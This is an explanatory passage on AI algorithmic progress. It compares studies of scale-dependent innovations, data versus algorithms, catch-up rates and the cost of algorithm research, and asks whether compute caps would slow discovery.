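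The first two rows account for 88% of the total. The total differs between versions of the paper. In the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold, with close to 90% from scale-dependent innovations. The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, and they suggest that better data, better tokenization or many small innovations could explain the gap. But the gap may not need much explaining, because the revised total is within about a factor of two of the 7,400-fold that follows from Ho and colleagues' preferred rate, and well inside their confidence interval.

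### How measured progress depends on the baseline

When an innovation is scale-dependent, the rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant, because they assume mixture of experts always gives a twofold gain.

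Byrnes imagines a field that switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then trained larger and larger transformers until 2025 without changing the algorithm. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold in that time, a method like that of Ho and colleagues would show algorithmic progress of 39% a year, although nobody had invented anything new during the period. For this reason, Byrnes considers the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact. He estimates that the total gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, is probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

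If the extrapolation holds, a developer today really does save compute by using a large transformer instead of matching its performance with an LSTM, so "artefact" is too strong a word for that saving. But the saving is a poor measure of how quickly researchers are finding new methods. Ho and colleagues considered this problem and tested equations in which the exponents could change over time. These predicted the data nearly as well as their preferred equation, so the historical data were not enough to settle whether the exponents had changed.

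At a fixed, modest compute budget, algorithms improved much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain over the decade could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a gain for 2017 to 2025 of 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did, but 155-fold if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving time lengthens from about 7 months to 13. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

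Much of the gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to algorithms therefore required both a new method and more compute, as did the logic problems that only a new solver on a new computer could solve. A developer who had the transformer in 2017 but never got more compute would have missed most of the later gain.

Even so, progress might have continued if everyone's compute had been fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer another reading of the same result. Researchers may have favoured methods that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, though we cannot tell from the historical record how many they would have found.

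### Extending small experiments to large models

The scale-dependence result relies on a long extrapolation. None of the runs exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for the 2023 estimate and 2 × 10²³ FLOP for the 2025 estimate. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. A 1,300-fold gain means an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 transformer, more than eight orders of magnitude above the compute used to train their largest LSTM.

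Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. With the curve fixed at its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the conclusion about where the gain came from is more certain than the estimate of its size.

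Their LSTM may also have performed worse than it could have. They found little earlier work on training large LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years tuning transformers, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the difference. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested xLSTM, which they helped to develop as a modernised relative of the LSTM. They trained 672 models, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP for each. At every budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard transformer.

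The historical comparison still holds, because xLSTM did not exist in 2012. But xLSTM suggests that the plain LSTM scaled poorly because of its particular design, and that attention was not the only way to fix this. The 352-fold gain is therefore relative to one old baseline, not a fixed property of the transformer. Other methods give much lower estimates. Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer, because their equation gave it nearly the same advantage at every scale.

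The reconstruction assumes that mixture of experts has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, which may make the scale-dependent share too small. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that this advantage grows with compute, and predicts that it exceeds sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for one configuration. Replacing two with seven would raise the total to about 11,800-fold and the scale-dependent share to 97%. However, that configuration postdates 2023, so the prediction indicates the design's potential rather than what labs had gained from it by then.

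Sanderson, Foley and colleagues are more optimistic about progress without extra compute in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They distinguish innovations that help at every scale from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. From published translation results, they estimate the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold and class it as compute-dependent. They conclude that hardware limits would slow progress but could not stop it, because some useful innovations do not need scale.

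Their own experiments support this only in part. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for the same number of steps. As they expected, two techniques that they class as compute-dependent hurt the smaller model and were close to neutral in the larger one. But the combined efficiency gain from three supposedly compute-independent techniques also changed with size, falling from 3.48-fold in the smaller model to 1.80-fold in the larger. If that decline continued, these techniques would save little compute at the frontier. However, two models that differ in size by a factor of about two are too few to establish a trend, and training both for the same number of steps gave the larger one less training relative to its size.

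### Better data as a rival explanation

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that both sides of this debate overlook the main cause, better training data. He thinks it accounts for a large part of the measured "algorithmic" gain, particularly in the three years or so before 2025. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Qwen3 performs far better, although the two models' architectures and training methods are nearly identical. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. He also points to two data-labelling companies that each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI labs.

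Millidge calls the argument "theoretically just vibes", and the comparison between Llama 2 and Qwen3 does not separate the effect of data quality from that of data quantity. Some of the improvement may also be limited to the kinds of tasks tested. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam, and Llama 2 to a child who has never seen the subject.

His explanation also concerns benchmark scores, whereas Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on general text. Adding thousands of worked mathematics problems to the training data may barely improve that loss, but it can greatly raise scores on a mathematics benchmark. The transformer could therefore be the main source of the gains in loss while data is the main source of the gains on benchmarks.

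Byrnes gives an example of how the explanations might fit together. A model trained with nanochat, a recent program by Andrej Karpathy, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, roughly a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code-level advances and 8-fold from better data. He offers these numbers as a plausibility check, not as measurements, and says he has no experience training language models.

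Millidge proposed a direct test: training old and new methods on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

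Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because a data effect plus a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But multiplying the separate compute savings, 12-fold and 3.7-fold, overstates the total nearly threefold. The product is 44-fold, while changing both together saved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplication also overstated the total when Gundlach and colleagues combined their components.

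The experiment starts in 2019, when the transformer was already standard, so it doesn't compare gains from data with those from the largest innovation of the period. Its models were also small. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Heavy filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a large model must train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was low but became harmful with enough compute. The 12-fold gain from data could therefore shrink at the frontier, whereas the transformer's gain grows.

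Patel and Han also think a compute multiplier understates the value of the work on recipes. Larger training runs tend to break down as numbers overflow, memory runs out or chips wait for one another, and much research on model design has gone into preventing these failures. Such an improvement may save almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but allow a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so part of researchers' contribution in these years was making it possible to use more compute.

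## New capabilities and cheaper old ones in 809 language models

Patel and Han could vary recipes and data separately because their models were small. Nobody outside the leading labs can repeat that experiment with a model the size of GPT-4, so most evidence about commercial models comes from comparing those that companies have released. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but find that better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for more modest performance.

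### How the regression divides the credit

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. The compute term means a model with ten times the compute should score 0.789 higher in log-odds, which raises a score of 30% to 49%, or 80% to 90%.

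The period term is a bonus for a model's release date, whoever made the model. It has three values, one for each period of nine to twelve months, and represents methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term is a fixed bonus for each of ten major developers, measured against small developers. It is the "secret sauce" of the title and could include private data, tuning methods or good engineering. The remainder is whatever the other terms don't explain about a single model.

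Dividing a bonus by 0.789 gives the base-10 logarithm of the equivalent increase in compute. Models from the last period have a bonus of 0.692 over models from the first, and 0.692 ÷ 0.789 = 0.877. Since 10^0.877 is about 7.5, a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model from the last. By the same conversion, advantages over small developers range from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Microsoft and Nvidia. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

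Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is left unexplained. The 80% to 90% figure comes from a different calculation, which breaks down the scores of only the best models.

### Top scores and modest scores

The next table gives the two comparisons behind the main findings. The first tracks the best score in the data, and the second tracks the smallest training budget with which a major developer reached a score of 15%.

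| | Best model: Llama 2 70B (Meta) to GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 (Google) to Minitron 4B (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
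| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which alone accounts for more than all of the improvement. The compute needed to reach the modest score fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold including small developers. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall.

The columns differ because they compare different pairs of models. Shared progress adds the same 0.7 in both, so the regression does not describe two kinds of software progress. If the score hardly changes while compute falls, the compute term must be negative and something else must offset it, so a comparison at a fixed score will always show a contribution from software.

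The 80% to 90% figure is also less informative than it sounds, because it is a share of each top model's score, not of the improvement from one top model to the next. Mertens and colleagues put compute's share at 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Those shares are consistent with counting compute from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting from 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

### Doubts about the compute figures

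OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The figure of 10^27.6 FLOP comes from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that estimates the size of undisclosed models, and it is probably far too high. A run of that size would cost about $9 billion at the chip price and utilisation that gave $225 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent only about $480 million on final training in all of 2024, which would buy roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used that much, training compute would have grown about 270-fold since Llama 2 70B, and compute's contribution would be 1.9 instead of 2.9.

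The starting point is also too low. Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which was more capable and had taken far more compute. If the compute behind leading models grew fivefold a year, it grew about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. With that growth, the regression's coefficient puts compute's contribution at 0.9, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress.

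Because the outside estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best model then becomes DeepSeek V3, with 10^25.8 FLOP, about 80 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Compute contributes 1.5, still twice as much as shared progress. But 10^25.8 is what the usual formula gives for all of V3's 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times as much as Llama 2 70B. With that figure, compute contributes 0.5, less than shared progress. Counting the idle parameters may also be why DeepSeek comes out as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

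The 50-fold fall leaves out some of the compute behind Minitron 4B. Nvidia made the model by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left with the larger model's help, and 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that analysts usually count only the small model's compute in such cases. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Microsoft's small Phi models also learned partly from text generated by other models. Some of Microsoft's and Nvidia's apparent "secret sauce" is therefore compute used earlier to train bigger models.

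The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which models are included. The 7.5-fold gain falls to 2.2-fold among the 122 models from major developers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Among the larger half of those models, it rises to 51-fold. In the full sample, the middle period's bonus is slightly higher than the last period's, so all of the shared gain came before mid-2024.

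The regression also cannot rule out the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments. When Mertens and colleagues let the value of compute change over time, it was 25% higher in the last period than in the first, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish this from no change. Including developer terms partly addresses Whitfill's objection that some labs have better methods than others, but it assumes that each lab's advantage stayed constant. The results are correlational and depend mainly on one benchmark. The 809 entries are also not fully independent, because 770 of them are versions of 211 base models.

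The regression shows that models with more compute tend to score higher, even after allowing for developer and release date. But the conclusion that compute outweighed everything else at the frontier depends on compute figures that are probably wrong.

### Measuring catch-up progress directly

Frontier progress is the rise in the highest capability any model has reached. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match.

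The simplest way to measure how fast algorithmic advances reduce compute needs is to choose a capability level, find the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The median rate across capability levels was 16-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months. An average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold a year, which halves it every two months.

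A critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for the result. Their developers had probably made up for weaker methods with a great deal of compute, so the next models to match them looked like enormous progress. Removing both models lowered the 60-fold estimate to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so they account for only a small part of the result.

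The broader worry about noise is harder to answer, because the rate at single capability levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. In an extreme example that Epoch AI gives from similar data, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month, that gain would reach 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. The index also includes tests of skills that nobody was training for in 2023, and it scores recent models with long reasoning, which uses more inference compute. Both choices make newer models look more efficient. MIRI's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

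Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to reduce the noise by combining many tests into one scale. Models quickly reach the top of any single benchmark, and developers rarely test old and new models on the same ones. The scale therefore treats each score as the result of a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

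Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If two models have no benchmark in common, a third model that shares a benchmark with each can link them. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166.

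To find the rate of software progress, they first worked out how much compute alone raises capability. They used three of Meta's Llama families, each with four models of different sizes and the same training recipe:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b, which stands for the quality of the methods, rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold. Among the models with the best methods for their date, whatever their capability, the saving was ninefold. These results depend heavily on which model family is used to estimate k. At the capability frontier, the yearly saving is fourfold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1.

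The same numbers allow a comparison with Mertens and colleagues. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added roughly 0.3 with compute held fixed. Better methods therefore account for a little over half of frontier progress, but the range for the 0.3 is 0.1 to 0.5, which puts their share anywhere from under a fifth to about nine-tenths. The remaining 0.25 implies that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend. This is more believable than an account that requires 5,000-fold growth in 19 months.

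### GPT-3's compute, five years later

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. He based it on the estimates above and the earlier threefold figure for 2012 to 2023. He also wanted it to cover post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason after its initial training on a huge body of text. None of the estimates fully covers that stage because public data on post-training compute are so scarce.

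Comparing just two models gives an estimate that relies less on statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, according to Epoch AI, and gpt-oss-20b scores far higher. To convert this difference into a reduction in compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with compute across OpenAI's models without reasoning training, then estimated how much compute a model on that trend would need to match gpt-oss-20b. The implied reduction is two- to fivefold a year, or about 30- to 3,000-fold over five years.

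The trend probably overstates the effect of compute, and so makes the estimated saving too small, because OpenAI improved its methods as well as increasing its budgets from one GPT model to the next. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, so it uses more compute on each question than GPT-3 did, and it may have learned from larger models. Still, the two models used about the same training compute, so it is hard to argue that methods and data barely improved. The comparison also illustrates catch-up, because larger models had reached gpt-oss-20b's level years earlier.

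Falling prices suggest the same conclusion, but they reflect the cost of running a model, not training it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year, and attributed only about threefold to algorithms after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

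### Why both camps can cite these results

People who think compute is the limit can point to the top of the table, where the best models also had some of the largest compute budgets, while those who think ideas are the limit can point to how much less compute the modest score came to require. The two views are usually reconciled by saying that compute determines how far the frontier moves and software determines how quickly everyone else can follow. This roughly describes 2022 to 2024, when each leading lab's next model was usually bigger than its last.

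It works less well for reasoning models, which solve problems in long written steps. Mertens and colleagues left these models out because they had no data on their inference compute. When they added ten of them, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but mattered less. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of normal frontier progress. A new method advanced the frontier while training compute fell, though GPT-5 also used more compute on each answer.

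A later study of similar data had more mixed results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. It fitted this boundary to older models and checked whether newer ones exceeded it. On MMLU-Pro they mostly did not, even among some 2,400 additional open models released up to March 2026. The coefficient from Mertens and colleagues implies that a tenfold improvement in efficiency on this test in a year would have raised the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP from 56% to about 74%. The lack of movement fits the regression's finding of no shared gain after mid-2024.

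The boundary kept rising on a set of hard mathematics problems, mainly for models with a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues found that before post-training, models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. Software progress in these years therefore seems to have been fast on skills that post-training could teach and slow on tests of stored knowledge. No single yearly rate describes both, which may be one reason published estimates differ so much.

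*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with smaller budgets could catch up considerably more slowly if leaders keep their methods secret, but will still close the gap in the long run as long as some progress reaches the whole field. The speed of catch-up matters for any rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites annual reductions of 3 to 60 times in the compute needed for a given capability, and concludes that such thresholds would have to keep falling. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $225 million at 2024 prices, would cost $25 million after two years at the low rate and about $62,000 at the high one.

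## What it costs in compute to find a better algorithm

Capabilities take less compute to reproduce as researchers find better methods, but finding those methods also takes compute. The evidence on how much compute the search needs seems to conflict. Published papers suggest that researchers developed many important methods with very little compute, yet AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of the models they release.

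The amount of compute needed to find a better algorithm matters for compute caps, which are legal limits on how much compute a developer may own or use. A cap would directly limit the size of the models developers could train, but it would slow the discovery of better algorithms only if that discovery needs more compute than the cap allows.

### The compute behind 36 published methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. Barnett chose innovations by adoption rather than citation count, and estimated the compute used to develop each one by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it.

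Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The two measures can differ widely because some methods need few total operations but many chips at once. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 1,000 TFLOP/s, the same as the H800. The table gives some examples, priced at the earlier rate of $225 million for 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | TFLOP/s | Approximate cost |
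|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Lets each token draw on all earlier ones | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | $90 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides the memory needed for training among chips | negligible | 50,000 | negligible |
| Chinchilla rule (2022) | Balances model size against training text | 1.05 × 10²³ | unknown | $236,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | $1,400 |
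| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Shrinks the memory a running model needs | 1.56 × 10²³ | unknown | $351,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10²³ | unknown | $866,000 |

The transformer's compute total includes the variants its inventors at Google trained to see whether changing one part of the design mattered. They trained every model on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At full speed, that machine would have taken about five and a half days to do all the work in the paper.

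Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP to develop. Eight of those nine do a mathematically identical calculation more efficiently, so engineers can check them with a few training steps instead of a whole run. They may still need a lot of hardware. The most demanding, a method for splitting one training run among thousands of chips, used hardware with the combined computing speed of about 480 H100s.

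Barnett then found that a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have allowed about half of the innovations. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. The whole catalogue adds up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $3.3 million to rent.

The result for eight H100s is weaker than the one for FLOP because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Hardware figures are missing for 11 of the 13 innovations that took the most FLOP. A team could run the experiments for these innovations on fewer chips by taking longer, but at 25% utilisation eight H100s would need about two and a half years to do the computation behind multi-head latent attention.

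The innovations that fit well under the GPT-2 limit are all older ones. Excluding innovations that took negligible FLOP, Barnett found that the compute used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. All eight entries from 2024 exceeded the GPT-2 limit, and seven of them used more than 30 times that limit.

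This growth may mean that researchers have used up the ideas that take little compute to find. It may also mean that they ran bigger experiments because they had more chips, and Barnett does find that papers with more hardware tended to use more FLOP. Even so, the compute behind a typical published innovation grew more slowly than the compute used to train leading models.

Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023 and the Chinchilla rule for 16%. The published experiments behind the transformer would have fit within a GPT-2 limit, but those behind the Chinchilla rule used about 50 times that much compute. So more than half of the gain came from a discovery that took very little compute, although developers needed far more to get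 most of its benefit.

### What labs spend on research

Company budgets give a very different impression. The next table compares the compute that four developers used outside final training runs. The OLMo 3 figure comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), and the others come from Denain and Wu.

| Developer | Total R&D compute | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|
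| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about 90% |
| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | about 88% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | about 77% |
| Allen Institute for AI, for OLMo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours, or about $17 million | 82% |

The OpenAI figure is based on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Reporters learned that OpenAI would spend $3 billion on training compute and record another $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, final runs would account for 12% of the total instead of 9.6%.

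OpenAI has not disclosed the cost of its final runs either. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch thinks that run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the top of both ranges and $3 per chip-hour, it would have cost $1.2 billion. That is still less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, so the finding that final runs took a minority of that spending is much more certain than the exact share.

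MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with estimates of the cost of the final training runs for models that each company released about three months after the spending. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending from 22.6% to 12.2%, but the lower figure is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes the research behind those models.

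The OLMo 3 figures are the most reliable because they come from the developers' own records. OLMo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute, a nonprofit that lets anyone inspect its models' data and code. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million chip-hours for the whole family, of which 6.85 million went to development, which they define as searches for good settings, tests of data mixtures, failed runs and ablations (trials that remove or change one component). The total excludes 4.9 million hours that the team used to generate training data on a different type of chip.

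The development share was 68.5% for pre-training, where the final runs are very large. It was 97.5% for mid-training, a later stage which uses carefully chosen data, and over 90% at every stage of post-training. The same group had earlier found a development share of about half for models with a simpler training process. They attribute the rise to the larger number of stages, since each has its own settings and data to test.

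*Apertus 1.5*, a 2026 report on a family of open Swiss models, gives less clear evidence of the same pattern. It reports that the main training runs used about 2 million of the 9 million chip-hours allocated to the project. The other 7 million cannot all be counted as experiments, because the 2 million figure leaves out post-training and some unlogged phases.

Newer company figures show how fast total spending has grown, but not how it divides between experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute at about $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. This suggests that the share outside final runs did not fall much, and may have risen. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, including both experiments and final runs, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Its compute and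 infrastructure expense was almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Why the two sets of figures are so far apart

Repeating every experiment in Barnett's catalogue, which covers a decade of work by many organisations, would cost $3.3 million. OpenAI spent more than a thousand times that in 2024, about $4.5 billion, on R&D compute outside final training runs. Even the Allen Institute's development work on OLMo 3 cost about $14 million, roughly four times as much as repeating the catalogue's experiments.

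Failed trials explain part of the gap. Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, and researchers seldom publish ideas that did not work. But even if they tried 30 ideas for every one that succeeded, at the same average cost, the catalogue would cost about $100 million, or 2% of OpenAI's spending for one year. Failures at that cost would have to outnumber successes by more than a thousand to one to explain the whole gap.

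Earlier research probably explains even less. The transformer's inventors took attention from earlier translation systems and divided text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which the catalogue lists separately at 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A full account of the compute used to develop the transformer would include such work. But experiments were generally smaller in those years, so including them would not raise a discovery's cost from $90 to $90 million.

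Confirming that a new method works at scale can cost much more. Because some gains shrink as models grow, a lab about to spend $225 million on a final run has good reason to try the method on a fairly large model first. One trial at a tenth of that size would cost about $22 million, nearly seven times the cost of the entire catalogue.

The catalogue contains a small example of this kind of checking. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply missing text between two passages, took 6.55 × 10²² FLOP in the original 2022 paper. DeepSeek used 8.64 × 10²² FLOP to test the method again before adopting it, even though another team had already succeeded with it.

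Much research compute also goes to work that few people would call discovering an algorithm. Choosing data mixtures and mid-training settings took 35% of OLMo 3's development hours. These choices improve a particular model and may have to be made again for the next one. OpenAI's 90% includes experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models), and models that the company never released.

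Finally, a lab's compute figures measure what it used, which may be much more than it needed. OpenAI's R&D compute budget was about 300 times as large as the one for OLMo 3, but both developers used 80% to 90% of it outside final runs. If finding good methods took a fixed amount of compute, OpenAI could have done it with a far smaller share of its budget. Experiments instead seem to expand with the budget, either because bigger models need bigger tests or because researchers can always find uses for spare chips.

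The spending is still evidence that experiments are valuable. OpenAI could have used those chips to train larger models or serve more customers, and its managers evidently expected more from research. But their choice is evidence about the value of a little more or less experimental compute. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government took away half of it, because a lab would cancel its least promising experiments first.

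### Whether a compute cap would slow discovery

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight, because researchers could still have made about half of the catalogued discoveries under limits far below what leading labs use. The true share is probably higher, since people short of compute can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier or turn to methods that suit small models.

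Barnett extends the conclusion to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies probably already have enough hardware to keep finding better algorithms, so the controls would do little to slow this part of their progress. Barnett, who works at MIRI and thinks slower AI development is probably worth the drawbacks, sees the result as a reason to combine caps with other measures, such as laws.

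Whether losing half of all innovations would be a dramatic slowdown depends partly on how "dramatic" is defined. If each innovation were equally valuable, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to about 1.7-fold, because the logarithm of the gain would halve. Over five years, efficiency would rise about 16-fold instead of 243-fold.

The effect also depends on when the cap begins. In one of Barnett's examples, a team with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper 25 times each month, but would need 13 years to repeat those behind multi-head latent attention. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that a cap at those levels might slow progress, though it would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

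People who see compute as the limit interpret lab budgets the opposite way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that labs spend so much on experiments because they must test whether algorithms still work at scale, which gives labs with more compute an advantage. It points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance rises with model size and data) and reasoning models were developed by OpenAI and Google, two of the labs with the most compute.

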